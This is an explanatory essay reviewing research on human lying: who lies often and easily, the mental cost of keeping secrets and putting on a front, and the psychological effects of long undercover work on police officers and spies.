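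This doesn't prove that prolific liars are a distinct kind of person. Removing the highest values from any very lopsided distribution will eventually bring the variance down to the mean, so the method would produce a dividing line even if people differed only in degree. The dividing line was also different in *Pathological Lying*, which used a similar method on another sample and counted anyone who told three or more lies as prolific.

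People might also lie about how much they lie. Serota and Levine describe a Dutch study by Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere in which people who admitted to more lies also reported higher rolls in a private dice game for money (r = 0.39). The surveys therefore seem to reflect real differences in how much people lie, though they would miss a frequent liar who denies lying.

A one-day survey can't distinguish a habitual liar from a usually honest person who lied a lot that day. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan later had 632 people report their lies every day for 91 days, and they reported 116,366 in total, or about two per person per day. According to UW-La Crosse's *How often do people lie?* (2024), about 75% of participants told between zero and two lies a day, while the top 1% averaged 17. About 58% of the variation in the daily counts came from lasting differences between people, and the other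 42% from day-to-day changes within each person.

The number of lies told per day varied most among prolific liars, partly because a higher average leaves more room to fall. Someone who averages 17 lies a day can tell ten fewer on a quiet day, which is impossible for someone who averages one. Nearly nine in ten of the lies were white lies, such as pretending to like a gift, so a high count is weak evidence of how well someone would cope with inventing an alibi.

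### Who finds lying less effortful

Age makes some difference. *From junior to senior Pinocchio* (Debey, De Schryver and colleagues, 2015) tested 1,005 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 6 to 77, using a Sheffield lie test with questions like "Can pigs fly?" Older children lied more accurately than younger ones, though not faster. Young adults did best, and performance declined through the rest of adulthood. The ability to stop a key press at the sound of a tone followed a similar curve, as one would expect if lying depends on response inhibition. But many mental abilities improve in childhood and decline later, so the similarity is weak evidence for inhibition in particular. The British Psychological Society's *How do lying skill and frequency change through life* notes that the study compared people of different ages and didn't follow anyone as they aged.

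Researchers have also tested whether people with better executive functions have smaller lie effects. *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* reviews several of these studies, whose results are mixed. People who were good at switching between tasks took less time to lie. In a Concealed Information Test, liars with stronger inhibition had smaller delays. But in one experiment, people with a high working memory capacity took longer to lie, relative to telling the truth, than people with a low one. This may be because they told the truth faster, rather than because they found lying harder.

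Researchers have studied this question most thoroughly in children. In a typical experiment, an adult tells a child not to peek at a toy and leaves the room. Many children peek. The adult returns and asks whether they did, and if they deny it, she asks what they think the toy is. A child who confidently names it reveals that they peeked.

*Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Sai and colleagues, which pooled 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged 2 to 19. The correlation between executive function and lying was 0.13, so executive function accounted for about 1.7% of the variance in lying (0.13² ≈ 0.017). If both measures follow bell curves, about 54% of children with above-average executive function would score above average for lying, compared with 46% of the other children.

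The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because a measure as crude as a single denial weakens correlations. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because an experiment that counts denials measures willingness to lie as well as skill. A child who admits to peeking may be unable to lie well or may be honest.

### Who gets believed

Observers are poor at telling lies from truths, but they agree to some extent about who looks honest. In 2008, Bond and DePaulo published a meta-analysis of how people differ in telling and judging lies. Verigin and colleagues report that it found a reliability of 0.58 for differences in how easy speakers were to detect, and 0.30 for differences in how readily judges believed people. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the same people consistently score high or low. Judges also differed less in accuracy than in how willing they were to believe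 others in general. Serota and Levine summarise the main result by saying that a judge's verdict depends more on how credible the speaker seems than on any other difference between individuals.

Some people seem honest whether or not they are lying. Such a person could be a very successful liar without any special skill, and might still find lying as much work as anyone else does. To measure skill, a researcher would have to compare how often observers believe a person's lies with how often they believe that person's true statements.

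*Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* tested whether mental ability makes lies more believable. The researchers recruited 400 Polish adults and found two divisive topics on which each had a clear view, such as compulsory vaccination or whether Robert Lewandowski is the best Polish footballer. Each participant defended their real opinion and its opposite, aloud and without preparation on one topic and in writing on the other. Three people then read each statement, or a transcript of it, and said whether they thought it was true. Participants also took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that involves finding the missing piece of a pattern, along with tests of working memory, task switching and verbal fluency.

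Only the reasoning test predicted whether people's spoken lies were believed. Each additional puzzle a person solved raised the odds of a higher credibility rating by about 5%, and the test explained about 3% of the variance. For written lies, the relationship could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that intelligence matters when a liar has no time to plan, but the data don't clearly establish this, because the estimated effects for spoken and written lies (0.05 and 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.02) may not differ.

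The analysis also covered only the lies. Intelligent people may make better arguments in general, in which case the judges would find their true statements more convincing too. The judges read transcripts, so the study left out voice and facial expression, which may be a large part of what makes someone seem honest.

Earlier research on mental ability and believable lying is just as inconclusive. In one study that the paper reviews, observers found people with better working memory more believable. In another, with 55 participants, intelligence was unrelated to how many observers a liar fooled. If mental ability helps people lie convincingly, the effect is probably small.

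### Psychopathic traits

Psychopathy combines shallow emotions, a manipulative and self-important manner, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Clinicians often describe psychopaths as natural liars. If they are right, psychopaths should show a small lie effect.

*Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature* (Verschuere and in ´t Hout, 2016) tested 52 violent male offenders in Dutch forensic institutions and analysed the results of 50. It measured their psychopathic traits with a questionnaire and used a modified Sheffield lie test. Before each question, a cue told the man to lie, tell the truth or choose for himself. He pressed a key to show which he would do, then saw the question and answered it. Each man started with €5 and lost 5 cents for every error and 20 cents for every slow answer. Since lies tend to be slower and less accurate, choosing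 to lie would usually lose him money.

When told whether to lie or tell the truth, the offenders took 1,525 milliseconds to lie and 1,422 to tell the truth, and they made errors on 32% of lies and 18% of truths. These differences were not reliably smaller in men with more psychopathic traits. The correlation between total psychopathy score and the extra time needed to lie was −0.11, but the sample was small, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.38 to 0.17. Lying could therefore still be somewhat easier for psychopaths, though the study rules out its being dramatically easier. The study had no comparison group of non-offenders.

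The men did differ in how often they chose to lie. They lied on 22% of the free-choice trials, and 42% of the men never lied on them. The third with the most grandiose and manipulative traits lied on 31% of these trials, compared with 10% for the lowest third. Verschuere and in ´t Hout suggest that the high scorers may be compulsive liars, who lie even when it is against their interests. They also mention that bored participants may have been choosing at random, since most of the high scorers lied on about half the trials. The penalties were also tiny, so some men may have lied just to amuse themselves. Based on the average error rates, the extra mistakes would lose a man less than one cent per lie, plus a little more for slow answers.

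Other research also suggests that narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy are related more to how much people lie than to how well. According to *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?*, people who score high on these traits lie more often and think they are good at it, but one study found they were no better at escaping detection.

*Pathological Lying* compared people assessed as pathological liars with other prolific liars. The two groups did not differ reliably in how many lies they told, but the pathological liars reported more trouble at work, in their social lives, with money and with the law. This suggests that pathological liars are distinguished partly by the harm associated with their lying. The comparison did not measure how much effort the lies took.

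### Do frequent liars find it easier?

There are some signs that some people lie more easily than others. Among the offenders, those who chose to lie more often had smaller lie effects, with a correlation of −0.38 for time and about the same for errors. In the Amsterdam study, people who reported more lies said they found lying easier and rated themselves as better liars, though the correlations were small. Verigin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 between people's ratings of their own lying ability and how many lies they had told in the past day.

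Practice may explain why some people lie more easily than others. But Van Bockstaele and colleagues found that practice helped mainly with rehearsed lies, so a prolific liar who tells everyone the same few lies might still struggle with a new one.

The causation could also run the other way, with people lying more because lying takes them little effort. The offender study's payment scheme encouraged this, since men who could lie quickly and accurately lost less money by lying.

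It is also possible that neither frequent lying nor ease of lying causes the other. Someone who feels little guilt might lie more often and also describe lying as easy, even if it takes them as much mental effort as anyone else. In the offender study, the task might also have produced the correlation. A man who always told the truth when given a choice lied on only a third of all trials, while one who lied on half of the free choices lied on half of all trials. Because of the truth proportion effect, lying often during the test could have made the lies easier for a while. Verschuere and in ´t Hout recommend repeating the study with equal numbers of lies and truths. Measuring each man's lie effect in a separate session, before he made any choices, would also remove the problem.

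Distinguishing between the other explanations would take different experiments. To test practice, researchers could randomly assign people to spend several weeks telling many different lies, perhaps in a bluffing game, and then measure their lie effect on new questions. To test whether people lie more when lying is easier, they could give half the participants a ready-made lie, keep the reward for lying the same for everyone, and see which half lies more.

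A diary study could also help, because how much people lie varies a lot from day to day. Participants could take a short lie test every evening, and researchers could check whether each person's lie effect was smaller after a day of frequent lying. Comparing people with themselves would rule out explanations based on lasting traits like guilt or intelligence, though a bad day might affect both the lying and the test.

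Following people for years would show whether a small lie effect comes before frequent lying or after it. PsyPost's *A 16-year study reveals how childhood lying patterns predict adult outcomes* describes a project that followed 3,017 children in Quebec, whose parents and teachers rated, at several points between the ages of 6 and 19, how often the children lied. A similar project could add a lie test at each stage, but it would need a better way of counting lies, because parents and teachers can report only the lies they notice, so the most convincing liars would look the most honest.

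## What does it cost to keep up a front or a secret for months?

A lie in a reaction-time experiment takes a second or two, but the husband who told his wife he was working late may have to keep the truth from her for months. He has to watch what he says around her, and he may also brood about it when he is alone. Research on everyday secrets suggests that brooding is more closely tied to unhappiness than hiding is. Earlier experiments instead measured how people perform just after putting on an act.

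### Acting out of character

Vohs, Baumeister and Ciarocco (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Self-Presentation*, suspected that making a particular impression uses up self-control, especially when people have to act out of character. In their first experiment, 69 students each brought a friend, and either the friend or a stranger interviewed the student about things like hobbies and social skills. People tend to boast to strangers and be modest with friends, so the researchers asked some students to do this and others to do the reverse. Everyone then worked on tedious multiplication problems until they gave up or half an hour had passed. Those who had boasted to a friend or been modest with a stranger gave up sooner.

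Three more experiments used different performances and different tests.

| The harder performance | Test afterwards | People | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasting to a friend, or being modest with a stranger | Persisting with multiplication | 68 | 0.8 |
| Men stressing their social skills, or women their achievements | Squeezing a handgrip | 58 | 0.8 |
| Trying to seem both competent and likable | Keeping a straight face during a distressing film | 60 | 1.0 |
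| Speaking as the only member of one's race the audience would hear | Persisting with unsolvable puzzles | 56 | 1.1 |

Vohs and colleagues give the average scores only in graphs, so the last column is an estimate from their test statistics. The formula is d ≈ 2√(F/N), which assumes groups of equal size. F measures the difference between conditions relative to the variation among people, and N is the number of people. Unlike the d for the lie effect, these values come from comparing different people. A d of 0.8 means the average person in the harder condition did worse than about 79% of those in the easier one.

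The third experiment comes closest to what a deceiver faces. Participants talked about themselves into a tape recorder for six minutes, and some believed that their listeners had learned to distrust what people say about themselves. Trying to seem competent and likable affected later self-control mainly in the participants who believed this. But nobody in these experiments had to keep up an act for long. The students in the first one were also told not to lie, so they could only pick real experiences that made them look good or bad.

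Vohs and colleagues also tested whether using self-control first makes people worse at managing an impression. In one experiment, students who had spent six minutes trying not to think about a white bear said they were more likely to blurt out whatever was on their minds. In another, students told to ignore words at the bottom of a video later scored 15.3 on a narcissism questionnaire, compared with 9.8 for students not given that instruction. If these results are right, someone keeping up a front is most likely to slip after a day that took a lot of self-control.

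### Does self-control run out?

The theory behind these experiments, known as ego depletion, holds that all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource. Holding back a remark, resisting a cake and persevering with dull sums would all use it, so someone who has just done one of these should do worse at another. After an evening of guarded conversation, the husband would find it harder to concentrate on his work or refuse a third drink.

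Many experiments seemed to confirm this. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, report that their earlier meta-analysis found an average effect size of d = 0.62. When other researchers corrected for the bias towards publishing small studies with positive results, the effect was close to zero. Another meta-analysis, described in *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, included unpublished studies and found a reliable effect only on standardised test scores.

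Hagger then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. People did either an easy or a difficult task involving the letter "e", then a reaction-time task in which some trials contained conflicting information (Drummond and Philipp, 2017). The difficult version had a trivial effect on later performance, not reliably different from zero.

Defenders of the theory replied that the replication's first task was too weak. Dang (2016) points out in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* that in the original version, people got used to crossing out every "e" before the rules changed and they had to stop themselves. The replication skipped that stage, so participants had no habit to override. But in 2021 Kathleen Vohs herself led another multi-laboratory test, with the analysis planned in advance, which also found little or no effect. Englert and Bertrams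 (2021) argue in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* that this test doesn't settle the matter either.

In a smaller replication, *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) used the same kind of video task as the narcissism study and found no drop in self-control afterwards. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) still believe that self-control depends on a limited resource, but accept that their theory needs updating.

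None of these replications asked people to put on a front, so they don't directly test the 2005 experiments. But those experiments used the same two-task design with about 60 people each, and their effects were larger than the 0.62 that later looked so inflated, so it would be surprising if they replicated.

The participants' own ratings of difficulty are more trustworthy, because they don't depend on the theory. In the third experiment, people who had to seem competent and likable to a distrustful audience rated the task's difficulty 6.3 out of 10, while those who could be themselves with a trusting audience rated it 3.4. The first two experiments offer less support. In the second, judges who watched the videos saw no difference in how hard people found the performance, so the only sign of extra effort was the handgrip result.

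Keeping up a demanding front is therefore hard work at the time, at least when the audience is suspicious, but there is no good evidence that a few minutes of it weakens self-control afterwards. People may still get tired after doing it for a whole day, which these experiments were too short to test.

### Hiding one fact in a conversation

Critcher and Ferguson (2014) studied something closer to a real secret in *The Cost of Keeping It Hidden*. In an experiment that Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) describe, heterosexual participants had to hide their sexual orientation during a mock interview. The interviewer asked about their ideal dating partner, so they had to avoid words like "he" and "her". Medical Xpress (2013) reports that after concealing something, people scored 17% worse on a spatial test and squeezed a handgrip for 20% less time.

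To find out which part of concealment impairs later performance, Critcher and Ferguson had people avoid particular words in an interview. Those who had to avoid common words like "don't" did worse afterwards at naming the ink colour of printed colour words than those who had to avoid rarer ones like "breakfast". People who had to add false content to their answers, without watching for anything to leave out, showed no measurable drop in later performance. Critcher and Ferguson conclude that the strain comes from monitoring one's speech rather than changing it.

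If so, leaving things out may be harder than it looks. A husband who says he was at the office makes one false claim, but if he truthfully describes the restaurant and leaves out his companion, he has to keep himself from saying "we" the whole time.

This conclusion has the same weakness as the 2005 experiments, since it depends on people doing worse at an unrelated task afterwards. The test may also have been too insensitive to detect a drop after participants added false content. In reaction-time experiments, which measure effort during the lie, false answers do take longer. The participants also had no practice at hiding their orientation, whereas someone who has kept a secret for a year may have learned to say "I" without thinking.

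### Faking a feeling at work

Many people have to keep up a front all day at work. A flight attendant, for example, has to be pleasant to a rude passenger. She can smile while still feeling annoyed, which researchers call surface acting. Or she can try to feel more sympathetic, perhaps by imagining that the passenger is afraid of flying, which they call deep acting. In surveys, workers who do more surface acting tend to be more emotionally exhausted, while deep acting is at most weakly related to exhaustion.

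This may be because a surface actor has to control her face for as long as the annoyance lasts, while a deep actor has less to hide once her feelings have changed. Faking an expression seems to take effort. In another experiment by Vohs and colleagues, people who suppressed or exaggerated their reactions to a comedy routine rated the difficulty at about 4.5, while people who reacted naturally rated it at 2.1. There is less experimental evidence about deep acting, because depletion research on controlling emotions has mostly studied suppression, as *Emotion Regulation, Effort and Fatigue* points out.

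The surveys don't prove that surface acting causes exhaustion. A worker who is already exhausted may only have the energy to fake a smile, and a miserable job could cause both the faking and the exhaustion.

Deep acting is a little like the self-deception that von Hippel and Trivers describe, but it has limits as a way to deceive people. The husband might be able to feel affectionate towards his wife before he gets home, but he can't make himself believe he was at the office.

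### Why secrets come back to mind

People can still think about a front or a secret when they are alone and have no one to deceive. Daniel Wegner, whose theory of thought suppression Sporer applied to lying, studied this with Julie Lane. They found that concealing a secret in conversation brings on intrusive thoughts about it, according to UVA Today, a University of Virginia publication.

Their explanation is that hiding a secret leads people to try not to think about it. On Wegner's theory, this effort keeps the thought ready to come to mind. When the husband thinks of his companion anyway, he tries harder to suppress the thought, and the cycle starts again.

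The same thing happens with trivial thoughts. When people try not to think about a white bear, the thought often comes back later.

Michael Slepian, a psychologist who has led much of the recent work on secrecy, argues in *The New Psychology of Secrecy* (2024) that secrets can come back to mind even when people haven't tried to suppress them. He thinks people keep returning to unfinished business, and a secret is never finished because they may have to hide it again tomorrow. Being easily reminded of the secret also helps them keep it, as when the husband is on his guard because his wife mentions restaurants. People also say they want to work through their important secrets, which is the opposite of suppressing them.

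Lane and Wegner's account traces preoccupation with a secret to the effort of hiding it, while on Slepian's account a person could become preoccupied with a secret that nobody has ever asked about.

### Everyday secrets

*The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) collected more than 13,000 real secrets by asking people about 38 common kinds, such as infidelity, money troubles and thoughts about someone other than one's partner. Scientific American reports that the average respondent was keeping about 13 of these kinds of secret, including about five that they had told nobody.

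People's minds wandered to their secrets more often than they had to hide them. One study, cited in The Psychologist, estimated that this happened 2.5 times as often. People have to actively conceal a secret only when they are talking to somewho mustn't know it and the conversation comes close to it. The husband may go weeks without such a conversation, but almost anything could remind him of that evening.

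Slepian and colleagues found that the more often people's minds wandered to their secrets, the lower the wellbeing they reported, even after the researchers accounted for how often people hid those secrets. How often people hid their secrets did not predict wellbeing once the researchers accounted for mind-wandering. Slepian reports that several later studies found the same pattern.

Hiding a secret could still do harm despite this result. If Lane and Wegner are right, hiding a secret makes people think about it, and thinking about it makes them unhappy. Controlling for mind-wandering would then remove the harm that hiding causes in this way. Hiding might also be too rare in these samples to have a visible effect. Someone who has to hide something in almost every conversation, as an undercover officer does, could be affected differently.

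Slepian describes research in which happy secrets, such as a planned marriage proposal, left people feeling energised. Someone planning a proposal has to hide it from the person they see most, so having something to hide can't be enough to make a secret a burden.

### Does thinking about a secret cause the harm?

Unhappy people may dwell on their secrets more. When Bianchi and colleagues surveyed people every two hours, those who felt bad at one point were more likely to find themselves thinking about their secret later. Slepian suspects that bad feelings and thoughts about the secret reinforce each other. He also cites a 2023 study of couples suggesting that preoccupation with a secret is a symptom of a poor relationship rather than its cause.

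*The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets*, a preprint that reports two studies, provides evidence for the other direction. In one study, 240 people kept a diary for 14 days, and in the other, 207 people answered questions several times a day for a week. People felt worse about a secret when it came to mind uninvited, both at that moment and about two hours later, but not when they thought about it on purpose. So the harm may come less from thinking about a secret than from being unable to choose when to think about it. But an event such as an argument with one's partner could both bring a secret to mind and make someone feel worse for the next few hours.

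Most of this research also relies on people to report both how often they think about a secret and how much it hurts them. A person who feels burdened by a secret may overestimate how often it comes to mind, and may not notice the many small moments when they steer a conversation away from it. Asking about secrets could also cause some of the distress. *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, which developed a questionnaire about the burden of secrets, found that burdened people had lower well-being when they took the survey, but the burden did not predict later changes in well-being. The researchers suggest that the survey may have briefly upset people by reminding them of the secret.

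Personality could also explain part of the correlation. Blomqvist, Csizmazia and Van der Hallen (2025), in *Self-concealment predicts use of secrecy and attitude toward secrecy*, surveyed 220 people and found that those with a general tendency to hide personal information kept more secrets, though they didn't consider themselves better at it. If such people are also less happy for other reasons, their secrets will look more harmful than they are. Slepian recommends comparing several secrets kept by the same person, which removes differences in personality but not differences between the secrets. An affair, for example, is likely to occupy someone's mind more than an embarrassing hobby, and also to do more damage to their life even if they never think about it.

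An experiment could settle the question, but researchers can't assign people serious secrets to keep for a year. Instead, they have asked people to recall secrets they already have. A 2012 paper by Slepian and others reported that people who recalled a big secret judged a hill to be steeper than people who recalled a small one, as if the secret were a physical weight. *The burden of secrecy?* (2015) describes two larger experiments that found no such effect.

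### What makes people hide, and what makes them brood

The size and direction of the harm are uncertain, but there is good reason to treat hiding a secret and being preoccupied with it as separate burdens, because they rise and fall for different reasons. In *Secrecy in Everyday Life*, Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues (2024) followed people's secrets over hours and days instead of asking them to look back over months. According to a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people hid a secret more when they spent more time than usual with the person they were keeping it from, and thought about it more when they felt worse about it than usual.

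How much people think about a secret also seems to depend on whether they feel ashamed or guilty about it. In *Shame, Guilt, and Secrets on the Mind*, Slepian, Kirby and Kalokerinos (2020) studied more than 6,000 secrets kept by 1,000 people. People thought more about a secret when they felt ashamed of it and less when they felt guilty about it. Slepian suggests that guilt directs people's attention to what they did and could do differently, whereas shame leads them to condemn themselves.

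If his wife goes abroad for a month, the husband rarely has to hide his secret, but he may think about it as much as ever. Practice might make it easier for him to steer conversations, but it wouldn't lessen his shame. Confiding in someone might help more, since Slepian finds that people who get support from a confidant dwell on their secrets less. A man who felt no shame would still have to steer conversations, but that would be his only worry.

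## What happens to people who live under a false identity for years?

Undercover officers have to keep up a false identity in almost every conversation, sometimes for years. Many become suspicious, anxious and lonely, and a few take on the habits or loyalties of the people they are deceiving. Isolation and divided loyalty seem to explain more of this than the mental effort of pretending, although studies of undercover officers haven't measured that effort directly.

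### Building a cover

*Mental Health Issues in Undercover Police Officers*, a research review by Moretti, Cavagnis and colleagues (2025), reports that officers spend weeks or months preparing an identity, studying the group they will join and learning any specialised knowledge they need. Officers under deep cover also carry false papers, change their hair and clothes, and have little contact with family or colleagues.

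A cover is easier to keep up if it stays close to the officer's real life, for the same reason that a lie is easier to tell if it changes only one detail of a true story. Two members of the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police that infiltrated political groups, kept their own first names. Jim Boyling became "Jim Sutton", as The Justice Gap's *Campaigner describes ‘profound violation’ and deception by undercover officer* reports, and Bob Lambert became "Bob Robinson", according to The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics*. If an old friend had shouted "Jim!" across the street, Boyling could have turned round without giving anything away. In Concealed Information Tests, the lie effect was largest for things like people's own names, so it helps an officer not to have to hide his reaction to his.

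Real skills help in the same way. An officer who used to be a plumber can pose as one and answer questions about the trade from memory. But the closer a cover is to the truth, the easier it may be for someone suspicious to trace the real person.

The Honolulu police also tried to reduce what undercover officers had to hide. They sent some recruits undercover before police school, partly so that the recruits wouldn't learn to talk and move like police officers. Gary Farkas describes this practice in his chapter of Reese and Goldstein's *Psychological Services for Law Enforcement* (1986).

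### How undercover officers fare

Farkas surveyed 82 current and former undercover officers in Honolulu. Their assignments had lasted from one month to four years and averaged 13 months. The table shows the percentage who said they often or always had each symptom.

| Symptom | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive suspicion | 15.2% | 44.0% | 19.5% |
| Nervous tension | 13.3% | 39.0% | 9.6% |
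| Loneliness or isolation | 19.4% | 37.0% | 37.5% |
| Relationship problems | 11.3% | 27.6% | 14.2% |
| Poor concentration | under 10% | 26.2% | 4.2% |
| Poor memory | 1.2% | 21.0% | 2.7% |

About half (52.5%) said they had developed psychological problems, on average five months into the assignment. Poor concentration and memory largely went away afterwards, but loneliness didn't. We would expect poor concentration and memory if playing a role takes up attention, but anxiety and lack of sleep could also cause them.

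Farkas then looked at which features of the work went with worse symptoms during the assignment. His statistical model explained 55% of the variation in symptoms between officers, and not being able to talk about the work accounted for 48 of those percentage points. The length of the assignment accounted for only two, with slightly milder symptoms in longer assignments. Officers may have got used to the work, or those who coped badly may have left early. Social Science Space's *Undercover pressures* (2013) cites Farkas for the opposite claim about length. Some officers were recalling assignments from years before, and a person who remembers a miserable year may rate everything about it badly, including the secrecy.

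Michel Girodo, a Canadian psychologist, gave symptom questionnaires to 155 agents at different stages of undercover work in 1991. Moretti and colleagues report that scores suggested a need for psychiatric help in 5 of the 60 agents who had trained but not yet started (8%), 9 of the 35 on assignment (26%) and 10 of the 60 who had recently finished (17%). Agents who had spent longer undercover were less depressed.

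In 2008, Love and colleagues found a different pattern among 1,071 officers in Michigan. Former undercover officers had the most symptoms, current ones had the fewest, and officers who had never worked undercover were in between. The harm may come later, but the way officers are selected could also explain this pattern. If supervisors choose healthy people for undercover work and withdraw those who struggle, the healthiest officers will be in the current group and the least healthy in the former one.

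Current officers may also hide their symptoms to keep the job. *The lack of mental health support for undercover officers* (Lubbers, 2016) reports that members of the Special Demonstration Squad who complained in the 1970s were considered wimps and risked removal from the squad. *Police spies had mental breakdowns* (Evans, 2012) reports that a squad officer from the 1990s, known as Peter Black, later sued the Metropolitan Police after he was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, and received a settlement.

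Many undercover officers cope well. Macleod (1995), in *Undercover policing: A psychiatrist's perspective*, assessed 37 agents in New Zealand, of whom 16% developed serious psychological problems, but 60% said they had gained something from the experience, such as confidence. Michael Vigil, a retired American drug agent interviewed in WESA's *Undercover agents job adrenaline can be addictive*, would quite like to go back.

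Personality may explain some of these differences. Macleod's clinical impression was that moderately narcissistic agents did the job best. Moretti and colleagues cite research in which extroverted, impulsive and narcissistic officers were more likely to misuse drugs or break rules, unless they also saw themselves as highly disciplined. Girodo found that agents who had taken more assignments had more drug, alcohol and disciplinary problems. But impulsive people may volunteer more often, so the assignments may not have caused the problems.

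### Taking on the role

Some undercover officers seem to behave like the person they are pretending to be even when they don't need to, or come to share the loyalties and values of the people around them. In 1980 the FBI interviewed 76 of its agents with extensive undercover experience. Farkas reports that the FBI found sympathy for the views of criminal targets and "corrosion" of the agents' own values.

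FBI agent Patrick Livingston spent two and a half years undercover in an investigation called MIPORN. Afterwards he behaved so erratically that his supervisor steered him into counselling, and police arrested him for shoplifting within two years of the investigation becoming public. He said that he slipped into his undercover persona without knowing why. He may have been right, but he was facing disciplinary action at the time, so the explanation was also a useful excuse.

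Another officer, Dan Black, was the youngest sergeant his Californian police force had ever had when he went undercover in narcotics at 27. Over two years he became an alcoholic and misused drugs. He then returned to uniform, divorced, left the force and committed an armed bank robbery two months later. Farkas took this story from *Playboy*. Rule, in *On Gary Marx's Undercover*, describes an officer who resigned, robbed several banks and went to prison. This may well be the same man, in which case the two accounts are only one piece of evidence. Rule was reviewing Marx's *Undercover* (1988), a broader study of American undercover policing based on interviews and unpublished documents.

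Such dramatic changes are probably rare. In the Honolulu survey, 16% of officers said they had frequently formed friendships or loyalties with criminals, and another 39% had occasionally done so, but only 4% said such loyalty had frequently affected their work. Farkas also compared 67 former undercover officers with 67 similar colleagues and found no reliable difference in how often they broke rules on later patrol duty. This comparison covered only officers who had stayed in the force. The five who had left and answered his survey reported much more criminal activity while undercover than those who stayed.

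### Evidence from the Undercover Policing Inquiry

The Special Demonstration Squad's officers often spent far longer undercover than the average Honolulu officer. A public inquiry into undercover policing in England and Wales has published an interim report on the squad's operations from 1968 to 1982 (Undercover Policing Inquiry, 2023). According to Garden Court Chambers' *The end did not justify the means*, the inquiry concluded that the police should have disbanded the squad in the 1970s.

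More recent hearings covered Boyling, who infiltrated the environmental group Reclaim the Streets from 1995 to 2000. In February 2026 a campaigner known as Monica told the Inquiry that he had deceived her into a six-month relationship. By her account he was a lead organiser of one of the movement's tours in 1997, and he once staged an argument and walked out of their flat while she begged him to stay. She now thinks he was manipulating her. He was still sending reports to his managers, and she was the ninth most reported-on person in his files, though to an outsider it might have looked as if the role had taken over his life.

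Boyling could have been attached to his new life and still done his job. Monica's testimony is good evidence of how convincing he was, but she can only infer what he was thinking.

Another officer, Mark Jenner, also deceived women into sexual relationships. The Justice Gap's *Undercover policing inquiry hears MI5 and anti-union bodies collaborated with ‘spycops’* reports that he called his actions cunning and cruel, and said he had been told officers could do almost anything except kill someone. If that is true, some behaviour that looks like role absorption may have come from a lack of rules. But Jenner had to explain himself in public, which gave him a reason to blame the squad.

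### Has the officer stopped pretending?

An officer might drift towards an assumed identity for either of two plausible reasons. The role may have become easy because he has partly stopped pretending, much as the flight attendant who comes to sympathise with a passenger has less annoyance to hide. Or he may have lost touch with old friends, made new ones and become unsure whom to be loyal to, in which case the drift has little to do with how much effort the role takes.

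The milder symptoms in longer assignments fit the first explanation, but a role can become easy without changing the person. With practice, participants in Hu and colleagues' study claimed a false identity almost as quickly as their own, though presumably none of them felt they had become that person.

In Honolulu, officers who grew more attached to criminals tended to feel more guilt during the assignment (r = 0.45) and a greater sense of being "unreal" (r = 0.35). This is the opposite of what we would expect if drifting officers were more comfortable because they had less to hide. Attached officers were also somewhat more likely to say that they had lacked backup or that their superiors hadn't made clear what they wanted. Officers who feel abandoned may look for loyalty elsewhere, but officers whose loyalty has already shifted may also judge their superiors more harshly.

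*Dissociative-type identity disturbances in undercover agents* (Girodo, Deck and Morrison, 2002) studied 48 federal officers during three weeks of undercover exercises. Half actively played a false identity, and the rest had more passive, supporting roles. The active group had no more trouble than the passive group with the false identity reappearing off duty, though the researchers had expected it to. The problem was more common in people prone to dissociation, which includes feeling detached from oneself, and in those who had changed their appearance. A three-week study is only weak evidence about people who play a role for years. The link with changed appearance gives some support to the idea that a more complete performance is harder to stop.

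In *Health and legal issues in undercover narcotics investigations*, Girodo (1985) rejected the popular idea that playing a role for a long time gives agents multiple personalities.

Macleod found that when assignments ended, all the agents felt an emotional let-down and recognised they had betrayed their criminal friends. They seem to have formed real attachments without forgetting which side they were on. On balance, the evidence favours isolation and divided loyalty as the explanation for drift, but most of it is about symptoms and feelings. A more direct test would be to give officers a short lie test every few months, with questions about their real and assumed lives. If the role became easy but their loyalties stayed the same, that would show ease alone doesn't cause drift.

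### Spies, and the people missing from the record

Spies under deep cover may have to keep up a false identity for longer than police officers do, but the evidence about them is worse. Farkas repeats a claim that Eli Cohen, an Israeli agent, became unsure of his own name and family after 18 months posing as an Arab businessman in Syria. The claim comes from a popular book about the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Syria hanged Cohen in 1965, before he could confirm it.

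Jack Barsky, an East German born Albrecht Dittrich, wrote about his life as a spy in his memoir *Deep Undercover* (2017). The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, sent him to the United States in 1978 with the identity of an American boy who had died. It ordered him home ten years later, but he refused to go. He says he stayed mainly because he couldn't bear to leave his small daughter. If we believe him, this is a clear case of a new relationship outweighing an old loyalty, but a former spy writing for American readers would naturally prefer to say he stayed for love.

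Other agents had families under cover and stayed loyal to the country that sent them. Andrey Bezrukov and Elena Vavilova, a Russian couple, lived abroad for about two decades as Donald Heathfield and Tracey Foley and raised two sons. They were caught because an informant in Russian intelligence betrayed them, not because their cover stopped being convincing. The FBI arrested them in 2010, and they returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange. Both have since spoken proudly of their work, although people living in Russia have good reason to do so.

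An accidental phone call exposed an undercover officer of the Special Demonstration Squad who called himself Simon Wellings. In 2004 he unknowingly phoned an activist during a meeting with police colleagues, and her voicemail recorded them asking him to identify people in photographs. The story appears in Holod's *Случайный звонок раскрыл агента под прикрытием* (2026), a Russian-language summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

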